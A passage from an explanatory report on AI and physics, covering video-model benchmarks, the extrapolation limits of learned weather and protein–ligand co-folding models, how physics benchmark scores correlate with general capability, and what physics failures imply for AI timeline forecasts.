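| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 50.1 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 40.5 | 24.9 | 12.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 34.9 | 28.2 | 25.2 | 25.6 |

ChatGPT-5.1 kept more than two-thirds of its score without the video, but lost nearly three-quarters of its score when the given value was unrealistic. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly rely on remembered facts about typical sizes and speeds. Puyin Li calls the models "very successful guessers" in Stanford HAI's *AI Can’t Do Physics Well* (2026).

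The altered questions are strong evidence that the models don't simply measure and multiply. They are weaker evidence that the models couldn't do so. Stanford HAI describes a question in which a car is 6,000 metres long and the model has to estimate its width. If the car looks two and a half times as long as it is wide, the right answer is 2,400 metres, but a sensible person might assume a typing error and answer 2 metres. A toy car is a fairer test because nothing about it is absurd. The video also made some difference, since removing it cost ChatGPT-5.1 17 points. (ChatGPT-5 did better without it, which suggests that it had trouble with the video itself.)

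The results for guided steps suggest that measuring is the main difficulty. The guidance reduced the calculation to counting pixels and doing a simple multiplication, yet most models did worse. If a model miscounts the length of the car in pixels, the error carries through every later step, whereas a guess based on typical speeds avoids the measurement.

### Does general intelligence need to learn from the physical world?

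Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Yann LeCun, one of V-JEPA's developers, is the best-known advocate of the view that general intelligence needs models that learn how the physical world behaves, and that text is not enough. He doesn't think models will learn this by generating pixels either. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, he considers systems like Sora a dead end, while Demis Hassabis sees Google's Veo as a step towards a world model.

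Results on the original IntPhys support LeCun's preference for abstract prediction, because V-JEPA did far better than a model that predicts pixels and much larger language models. So do the Physics-IQ results in which V-JEPA 2 chose better videos than language models did. But on the main set of IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than two points, and both were close to chance. Learning abstractly from video has helped with simple scenes, but so far there is little sign that it solves harder ones.

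Some researchers go further and argue that a system has to act in the world, because watching alone can't separate causes from coincidences. Motamed and colleagues, in describing this argument, point out that a child can push a toy and see what changes. V-JEPA is a partial counterexample, since it learned from recorded video alone that objects don't vanish. Its weakness on collisions fits the argument better, though the low frame rate could also explain it.

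These tests show that particular systems lacked an ability that nearly all people have, which is enough to rule them out as AGI under Hassabis's definition. None of the tests can establish the larger claim about general intelligence. The results don't imply that learning from the physical world is the only way to gain the missing ability, or that a system without it must do badly at unrelated tasks.

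Those who think the failures matter less have three main replies. The first is that developers train video generators to produce convincing footage, so a physically wrong video may reflect what training rewarded rather than what the network has learned. The improvement from choosing among 16 candidates supports this, as does the earlier finding that a generator's internal activations can contain information about motion that its videos don't match. Unwanted camera movement, which isn't a physics error, also lowered Sora 2's score. This reply doesn't explain failures on IntPhys 2 or QuantiPhy, because neither requires a system to generate video.

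Larger models score higher on the full QuantiPhy benchmark, but show no such trend on the altered questions. On the full benchmark, Qwen3-VL scored 29.0 with 2 billion parameters, 38.8 with 8 billion and 46.0 with 32 billion, though the second fourfold increase in size brought a smaller gain than the first. The InternVL family shows a similar rise. On the altered questions, Qwen's scores were 25.2, 12.0 and 34.0 in order of size, and InternVL's were 22.5, 29.7 and 12.1. Larger models may therefore be better at estimating typical values without being reliably better at measuring. That would agree with the Kang group's finding that more data didn't reliably help with unfamiliar speeds.

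Progress between generations of video generators is weaker evidence about scale, because new versions usually differ in data and training methods as well as size. Sora scored 10.0 on Physics-IQ, and Sora 2 scored about 42 at its release. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports ByteDance's own ratings for physical phenomena, which rose from 1.92 out of 5 for Seedance 1.5 to 3.31 for Seedance 2.0. We can't tell how much of these improvements came from scale.

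The last reply is that an agent can calculate or simulate what it can't picture. This is very plausible for QuantiPhy. An agent could run an existing program that tracks objects from frame to frame, read off the car's length and movement in pixels, and do the multiplication exactly. It would also handle the toy car correctly if it used the length given in the question.

Simulating the dominoes would be harder, because the agent would first have to estimate their spacing, the position of the duck and perhaps the friction of the table from the picture. Spilled liquids and soft pillows would require many more measurements. The published scores come from models that answered directly or generated video, not from agents with tracking and simulation software, so they neither support nor refute this reply. The best evidence for it is that agents now solve written physics problems very well, but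 in those problems someone has already turned the scene into words and numbers.

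## Weather and molecular models in everyday use

Weather services and drug researchers have begun to rely on networks that learned physical behaviour from atmospheric or molecular data instead of from equations. These networks are very accurate on average. The networks that forecast orbits and rolling balls in the controlled experiments were also very accurate on average, but they failed when researchers gave them unfamiliar cases or new tasks. Several groups have now looked for similar failures in weather and molecular models.

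### Two ways to forecast the weather

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. A computer applies the equations for air movement and heat to every cell, moves time forward by a small step, and repeats. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that these equations apply to record-breaking weather, such as the hottest day ever measured, just as they do to any other weather.

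A learned model replaces the equations with a network. FourCastNet, an early example, takes in 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and returns their values six hours later. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own output as the next input. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, so the equations still influenced the data. Most learned models also need a conventional system to prepare their starting state, but once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional models.

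### Removing the strongest storms

A network that has learned how storms work should be able to forecast strong storms using what it learned from weak ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training copies of FourCastNet on data with no strong tropical cyclones.

The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained other copies on an equally small dataset that kept the strong cyclones. All the copies then forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals.

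One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. The copies of the network trained on strong cyclones nearly always forecast that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals. The copies trained without them always forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals for all five days. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the network weakened it towards the range in that data, much as the video generators shifted unfamiliar ball speeds towards those in their training data.

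All the copies did about equally well on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so nobody could have spotted the problem from the usual scores.

The reduced dataset still included storms outside the tropics with very low pressures, but these didn't help, probably because temperature contrasts drive them, while tropical cyclones run on heat from condensing water vapour. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the network forecast that every Category 5 storm in that region would intensify. For 3 of the 13 storms in the Western Pacific, it did about as well as a copy trained on the full dataset. So FourCastNet had learned something from strong cyclones in one ocean that applied in another, but it couldn't learn this from weak cyclones.

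It had also missed a physical balance that real cyclones approximately obey. Above the lowest layer of air,

g × slope of the pressure surface = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed around the storm, r the distance from its centre, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a factor that depends on latitude. With winds of 50 metres per second 100 kilometres from the centre, at a latitude of 20 degrees, a surface of equal pressure should rise by about 2.8 metres per kilometre outwards. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's winds and pressures didn't match in this way. The mismatch was about as bad in the fully trained copies, which forecast strong storms fairly well, so it can't be the main reason the others failed.

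Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same difficulty with unseen storms, because their training is similar. They tested only FourCastNet, partly because it needed little enough compute that they could train it 25 times.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather also tests models on unfamiliar cases. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified every time in 2020 that a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, often counting neighbouring places separately for the same event. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

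The learned weather models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based model HRES across all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking days at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

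Two replies in October 2026 disputed this, both pointing out that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. GraphCast was trained this way. Pangu-Weather and Fuxi minimised absolute error, which favours the median, but forecasting the median also understates unlikely extremes. Suppose the temperature two days from now is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the local record is 40. The best forecast by squared error is 39, which is below the record and 3 degrees too low if the temperature reaches 42. A model could therefore have the probabilities exactly right and still look unable to extrapolate.

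This helps explain why the learned models forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. A single physical run that picked one of the two outcomes at random would forecast 36 half the time on record days. Like a forecast of the average, it would be 3 degrees too low on average, but its mean squared error would be 18 instead of 9. So either the learned models fell short of an ideal average, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or HRES had some other advantage, such as finer detail or a warm bias.

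The choice of reference data can also change which model has smaller errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid. For heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was also used as the truth, but larger errors when HRES's own starting states were used instead. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

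A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physical one for 2022. The comparison used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a heat record is broken, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't.

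| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead (%) | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | baseline | 39–45 |
| Physical model with statistical correction | 14 | 9–16 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21 | 11–21 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24 | 9–17 |

After a simple statistical correction, the physical ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles did, but it then forecast records about 40 percent too often. Much of the physical model's weakness was therefore that its range of forecasts was too narrow and somewhat too cool.

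These figures score the forecasts against the European Centre's starting states. When ERA5 was the reference instead, the physical ensemble beat both AI models on the Brier score for records at some forecast ranges. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records and the starting states about 796,000, but fewer than 320,000 appear in both. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, though by a smaller margin, so the result for heat looks reasonably solid.

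Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with a physical one and found that the AI ensembles' lead in forecasting heat was larger at temperatures further above the old record. Two days ahead, they beat the physical ensemble by 18 to 34 percent at the record and by 55 to 62 percent at a threshold two standard deviations higher. But only 28 readings passed the higher threshold, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because the physical ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. On those 28 readings, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 percent worse than the physical ensemble's. The AI ensembles' advantage was less consistent for wind, and one of the four did worse than the physical ensemble throughout.

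These results don't overturn the cyclone experiment. Record heat in London may be ordinary summer weather in Seville, and a network trained on global data has examples from Seville. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast also forecast the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, possibly because it had learned from similar events elsewhere. Sun and colleagues set a much harder test by removing strong cyclones in every ocean from the training data.

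Newer models forecast cyclones better, but they had strong cyclones in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 cyclones. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast locations better than the physical ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms the study could score, but it still underestimated peak winds. Tracks are easier to forecast because they depend largely on large-scale winds that aren't rare. Unusual tracks can still be hard to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physical models on tracks overall but did poorly on typhoons that turned suddenly.

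### The missing butterfly effect

In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Tobias Selz and George Craig asked in 2023 whether learned models reproduce this growth. They found that models such as Pangu-Weather and Aurora did not, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2026). The 2026 study tested four newer models, in which errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models still had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth.

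This may do little harm to daily forecasts, because real measurement errors are far from tiny. It matters more if someone uses a learned model to study the limits of forecasting. In a hypothetical case where a tiny error really doubles every hour, making the starting error a thousand times smaller would extend a forecast by only about ten hours, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A researcher using a model in which errors doubled every two days would calculate a gain of about 20 days.

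### Drugs that should no longer fit

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of the protein and the position of the attached molecule together. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position about 81 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the best earlier method.

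In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether such models use the forces that hold the molecule in its pocket. They started with the enzyme CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. To disrupt the pocket, they altered all 11 amino acids that touch the ATP, and ran four co-folding models on each altered version. Then they simulated the physical forces to estimate how often the ATP would stay bound.

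| Change | ATP bound in the simulation (%) | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | All place ATP roughly correctly |
| Side chains removed | 42 | All keep ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket filled with bulky groups | 0 | Two keep ATP fully inside, and the others stay biased towards the pocket |
| Chemical properties reversed | 0 | All keep ATP in the pocket |

Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. When the researchers replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positive groups, which the pocket should repel, all four models at first barely moved the molecule. Even at the highest charge, only AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted it, and only partly.

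CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorized it. But three of the four behaved the same way with MEK1, a protein complex absent from all four models' training data. The researchers also altered the pockets of 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Where its confidence was above 80, it placed 78 percent of the molecules correctly before the changes and still put 42 to 52 percent in the original position afterwards.

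Not all of those are errors. In the simulation, ATP was bound 42 percent of the time even without the side chains, because it could still touch the protein's backbone, so that prediction is defensible. Masters and colleagues didn't simulate all 285 complexes, and their simulations are also models rather than laboratory measurements. The bulky and reversed pockets are much stronger evidence. Moving the molecule can also be wrong. When the researchers added one small methyl group to a sugar, Chai-1 placed the sugar outside its pocket, although it stayed bound 81 percent of the time in the simulation.

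The models' inputs may explain much of the bias. Most of the models look up related proteins in a database before predicting. Changing 11 building blocks leaves most of the protein intact, so the search probably returns the same relatives and gives the model nearly the same information. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy strongly tracks similarity to the training data, which also suggests a heavy dependence on familiar examples.

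### Building the physics in

One remedy is a hybrid weather model such as NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with conventional equations for atmospheric motion. Zhang and colleagues consider hybrids promising because known laws could keep forecasts sensible outside the training range. Sun and colleagues are more cautious because a hybrid may still have too few examples of the rarest storms, and they want proof from tests like theirs. Another remedy is to generate extreme storms with a physical model and add them to the training data.

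Molecular researchers have similar options. *Antibacterial Drug Discovery* describes NeuralPLexer, a co-folding model with built-in biophysical constraints. Researchers can also use a learned model for one step and physics for the next. They often take a protein structure from AlphaFold 2, then use a physics-inspired formula to score how well candidate molecules fit it. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that such searches have found new binding molecules about as well as searches that start from experimental structures. A network can therefore be useful in drug discovery without learning the physics of binding.

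### What a narrow model can tell us

FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones and AlphaFold 3 given a protein with a ruined binding pocket show the same weakness. Both are accurate on cases like their training data, but when conditions change, their predictions still tend to resemble those cases. An average score can't reveal this if the test contains few unfamiliar cases. Learned models can do much better when the training data include something physically similar, such as cyclones in another ocean.

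That is useful evidence about what networks learn from recorded data, but poor evidence about how close AI is to general capability. It should worry anyone who plans to build a general system from such data alone. But FourCastNet accepts 20 weather variables and returns 20, so we already know that it can't do unrelated tasks, and a cyclone forecast wouldn't change our minds, whether it was good or bad. The same is true of WeatherNext 2's success with record heat.

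A language-model agent could check a learned model's answer by running a conventional weather model or a binding simulation. It would first have to suspect that the answer needed checking, and none of these studies tested whether an agent would.

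## Whether physics scores track general capability across models

Language models, unlike weather models, can be tested on almost any task, and many have scores on the same benchmarks. If physics is a good sign of general capability, models that do well on physics benchmarks should also do well on unrelated ones.

### From a table of scores to a common factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Because some benchmarks are harder than others, researchers subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which is 1 if two benchmarks agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. (A rank correlation uses only the order of the models.)

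Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If every weight in this first component is positive, models that are strong on one benchmark tend to be strong on the others. If p benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and r isn't negative, the first component's share of the total variation is

share = [1 + (p − 1) × r]/p

The first component's share of the variance is 1/12, or 8 percent, for 12 uncorrelated benchmarks and 81 percent for 12 benchmarks that correlate at 0.79. A large first component is therefore mostly another way to report a high average correlation, and it doesn't show why the benchmarks correlate.

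Factor analysis is a related method that models only the variation in scores that benchmarks share. A benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores are related to a factor. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often run the same analysis on random numbers and discard any factor no larger than those from the random data.

Psychologists have used these methods on human test scores for over a century. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. Twenty models could all be bad at most tasks and still show a strong general factor if the better models were better at every task.

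### A strong factor in most datasets

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 language models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The first principal component of their benchmark scores explained nearly 80 percent of the variation. In the same year, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Their general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters, so larger models tended to do better across the tests.

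Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors rather than one, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The number found depends partly on the benchmarks and on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. Its comparison with random numbers supported one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores.

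Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

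This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to put models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that converts a model's index value into an expected score. In its simplest form, the curve is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of the curve. Take an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1. A model at 150 should score 50 percent, one at 170 about 88 percent and one at 190 about 98 percent. A model at 200 would score 99 percent, so this benchmark hardly separates the last two.

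### Where the physics benchmarks fall

Few of these analyses include a physics benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation in the data behind the index. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes physics, has the largest weight, at 0.30. But a programming benchmark has a weight of 0.29 and a mathematics benchmark has 0.28, so science questions seem to be no better than programming questions as a sign of general capability.

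Epoch's data also include the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), in which a model predicts from a picture of a ball and some ramps where the ball will land. VPCT isn't among the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in the first component, but it appears in a second, much smaller component, where its weight has the opposite sign to those of computer-use tests.

The most direct evidence comes from *One Capability or Many?* by Zhu (2026), who is not the Zhu who led the work on CritPt. The study used Artificial Analysis scores from July 2026 for the 96 configurations with results on all 12 of its benchmarks, including CritPt. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so some models appear more than once. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation, and only one factor was larger than chance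 would produce.

Zhu then removed the part of each score predicted by the model's release date and forced the analysis to produce three factors anyway. CritPt loaded at 0.99 on the third factor and near zero on the other two. Humanity's Last Exam had the next-highest loading on the third factor, at 0.49, while GPQA Diamond loaded at 0.04.

This is only weak evidence of a separate physics ability. Zhu makes clear that the random-number comparison didn't support three factors. A factor that one benchmark follows almost perfectly also reflects little more than scores on that benchmark. CritPt scores were bunched near zero, so a few strong models probably had a large influence on the result. These scores also came from the original test, in which Ansari and colleagues found many faulty questions.

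The three factors were also strongly correlated, the third at 0.67 with the first and 0.72 with the second. Combined with the loadings, these figures imply that after the adjustment for date, CritPt still correlated at about 0.7 with GPQA Diamond and about 0.6 with GDPval, a test of paid professional work. So among these models, those better at hard physics problems were usually better at other things too. But a correlation of 0.7 means that one score accounts for only about half the variation in the other (0.7² = 0.49).

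*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the closest study for physical skills that depend on vision. It uses the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and robotic reasoning, such as judging depth or pointing to free space on a table. None of the tests is about the laws of physics. The average correlation between tests was 0.487, much lower than in Zhu's data, and the first component accounted for 55 percent of the variation.

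That component had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a general component that Navasardyan and Davtyan built from nine benchmarks that don't test spatial skills. When they removed the general component from each spatial score, the average correlation between the spatial tests fell to 0.25. About half of what these tests had in common was therefore general capability. The tests also reflected some specific skills, and scores on two pointing tests were still closely correlated. Among models of similar general capability, scores for reasoning about space in videos were negatively correlated with scores for comparing several images.

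### Two physics tests, five models

Two physics tests can also rank the same models differently. Five models have scores on both TheoPhysEval, which uses well-posed problems, and FrontierPhysics, which uses whole research projects. The table shows Chandra and colleagues' results with web search and the overall pass rates from You and colleagues.

| Model | TheoPhysEval (%) | Rank | FrontierPhysics (%) | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
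|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 1 | 23.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | 2 | 27.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68 | 3 | 0.0 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42 | 5 | 4.2 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10. For n models without ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences)/[n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5

Five models are too few to prove much. Of their 120 possible orders, 27 would agree with the TheoPhysEval order at least this well, so a random order would give a rank correlation of 0.5 or more about 22 percent of the time. The lower FrontierPhysics ranks are also uncertain, since GLM passed 7 of its 168 attempts and DeepSeek passed 6, a difference of one attempt. DeepSeek also ran in Codex for one test and in Claude Code for the other.

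The correlation between the scores themselves, rather than their ranks, is 0.85, because Astra and Opus are far ahead of the other three models on both tests. If an attempt at FrontierPhysics only has to pass the numerical checks, the rank correlation rises to 0.8. The same models are clearly strong on both tests, but the order within the stronger and weaker groups differs, partly because FrontierPhysics also requires a sound paper.

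### Why the scores rise together

The simplest explanation for a general factor is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch warns that its correlations depend on the range of models included. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and the newer of those two would score higher on almost any test. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

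Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 with each other and at 0.7 with release date. The correlation that remains after allowing for date is

(0.79 − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.59

That is still substantial, but for a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month, 0.59 is a better guide than 0.79. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, adjusting for date reduced the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error included no reduction. Zhu notes that later models really are better, so the adjustment also removes some real differences in capability.

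Release date is a proxy for many things that change together, including training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). If more compute strengthens a single ability that helps with every task, physics scores are a good sign of that ability. But companies with more compute can also afford more training data for each subject separately. Epoch AI calls these two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds and notes that benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

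Epoch's second component is slight evidence for the contingent world. It separates tests of agents from tests of vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models at the agent end are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch doesn't consider this strong evidence, because the component was only borderline significant. The component also predates the current models.

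Training a model specifically for physics, as P1's developers did when they used reinforcement learning to prepare it for physics olympiads, would make its physics score less informative about its other abilities. Most models in the correlation studies got better at physics while their developers were also improving them at many other things. If a developer raises only the physics score, we can no longer use those correlations to predict how the model will do on other tasks. To find out whether the training had wider benefits, researchers would have to compare the model with the one it started from on tasks unlike physics problems. A large gain on those tasks would be better evidence for the deep world than any correlation across existing models.

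Saturation also lowers a physics test's correlation with other tests, even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before. Astra scored 49 out of 50 on TheoPhysEval, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. When several models are near the maximum, a few lucky or unlucky answers decide their order. The same happens when most scores are near zero, as they were on CritPt in 2025.

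### What correlations miss about a single model

Even a strong correlation allows many exceptions. If physics scores correlate at 0.7 with scores on another task, and both follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average in physics should score 0.7 standard deviations above average on the other task. But the typical error of that prediction is √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71 standard deviations, so about one such model in six would score below average on the other task.

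A correlation doesn't show a weakness that all the models share, because it compares models only with one another. Subtracting 40 points from every model's score on a benchmark would leave every correlation in the table unchanged. Intuitive physics could correlate strongly with general capability across models even if they were all far worse at it than a person, as on IntPhys 2.

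## What failures in physics imply for timelines

A weakness that every current model shares could delay general capability if it takes many years to overcome, but we can't tell from a failed test how long that will take. Some forecasters have tied their predicted dates to physics, and some researchers have treated failures in physics as signs of a lasting limit. A few of those claims are now old enough to check.

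### Equations for a virtual world

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. To reach one of the survey's milestones, an AI must, after "spending time in a virtual world", "output the differential equations governing that world in ...". In the survey's example, an agent experiments with a ball in a game engine where Newtonian mechanics holds exactly, then writes down Newton's laws of motion.

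A differential equation relates a quantity to its rates of change. Suppose the agent drops the ball and records its height every tenth of a second as 0, −0.049 and −0.196 metres. Adding the first and last heights and subtracting twice the middle one gives −0.098. Dividing by the square of the time step, 0.01, gives an acceleration of −9.8 metres per second squared. If balls of other weights, thrown at other speeds, give the same number, the equation for the height y is

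d²y/dt² = −9.8

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer from 52 respondents in the 2016 survey was 14.8 years, or about 2031. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents in 2023 gave even odds of reaching the milestone within 12 years, or by about 2035. They expected only six of the 39 tasks, including this one, to take more than ten years. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also compares respondents who answered in the same format in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 answers were about 3.5 years longer, although a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.058).

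Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for discovering the physical laws of a virtual world moved about four years later, while forecasts for AI as a whole moved earlier. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the date for even odds fell from 2061 to 2047. The samples for individual tasks are small, but nothing in these answers suggests that respondents used the discovery of physical laws as a gauge of general progress.

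*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, put the date for automating every task at 2042. They answered in December 2024, before CritPt existed, so their forecast can't reflect the results of that or any later physics test. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. That 56-year difference in wording is far larger than the five-year change in the forecast since 2023.

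Whether an AI has already met the virtual-world milestone depends on how strictly we read its wording. The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year. By that standard, the task with the ball in the game engine is very probably feasible now, since GPT-5 found about 90 percent of the easy altered laws in NewtonBench in 2025. The wording would also allow a language model to recite Newton's laws without interacting with the ball. But if "a virtual world" means any world, the milestone is still some way off, since the best agent passed only 26 percent of the stranger worlds in DiscoverPhysics on a single attempt.

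### Hassabis's dates

When Demis Hassabis proposed his test in February 2026, he expected AI that reasons much as a person does in five to eight years, or between 2031 and 2034, according to HotNews' *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026). In May, according to Mentat, he narrowed his estimate for human-level AI to "around 2030, plus or minus a year".

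The middle of his range therefore moved about two and a half years closer in three months. In May he still thought that current systems clearly couldn't pass the test of inventing special relativity from older physics, so something other than test results must have changed his estimate. A person can consistently think that AI fails the test completely today and will pass it in four years, if engineers know how to build the missing parts. HotNews reports that he wants to combine the planning ability of systems like AlphaGo with the scale of today's large models.

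Yann LeCun's position is harder to turn into a date. He argues that general intelligence requires models that learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, improving language models alone won't produce it, but the arrival date also depends on how quickly researchers develop models that can learn this.

### How earlier conclusions have fared

In the 2025 CritPt paper, Zhu and colleagues drew two conclusions from the models' low scores. They thought a benchmark like theirs might stay difficult for new generations of models for a substantial time. They also thought, as The Decoder reported, that a research assistant was a more realistic goal for the foreseeable future than an AI scientist.

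The expectation of lasting difficulty proved wrong within about a year. GPT-5 scored 5.7 percent on the original version in 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 87.5 percent on the Yale group's corrected version. Some of that rise came from the correction, which roughly tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. If it had also tripled GPT-5's score, GPT-5 would have scored about 17 percent. This is a rough guess, since the correction might help different models by different amounts, but it suggests that 2025's models were weak and that most of the later gain was real, with some of it coming from tools.

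The conclusion about research assistants has held up better. The best agent passes 27 percent of its attempts at FrontierPhysics, and Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. Schwartz's project also supports it, since Claude did most of the work but would have submitted a false result without him. The Decoder notes that OpenAI aims to have a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, so this conclusion may soon face a harder test.

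Other claims have had less time to be disproved. Tom Zahavy's argument that language models can't make the leap to new axioms and Hassabis's remark about special relativity both date from 2026, and nobody has produced a clear counterexample to either. Kang and colleagues found earlier that scaling alone doesn't uncover physical laws in video. That finding still holds in a weaker form, because later generators learned a subtle property of a swinging lamp, but only in a narrow setting.

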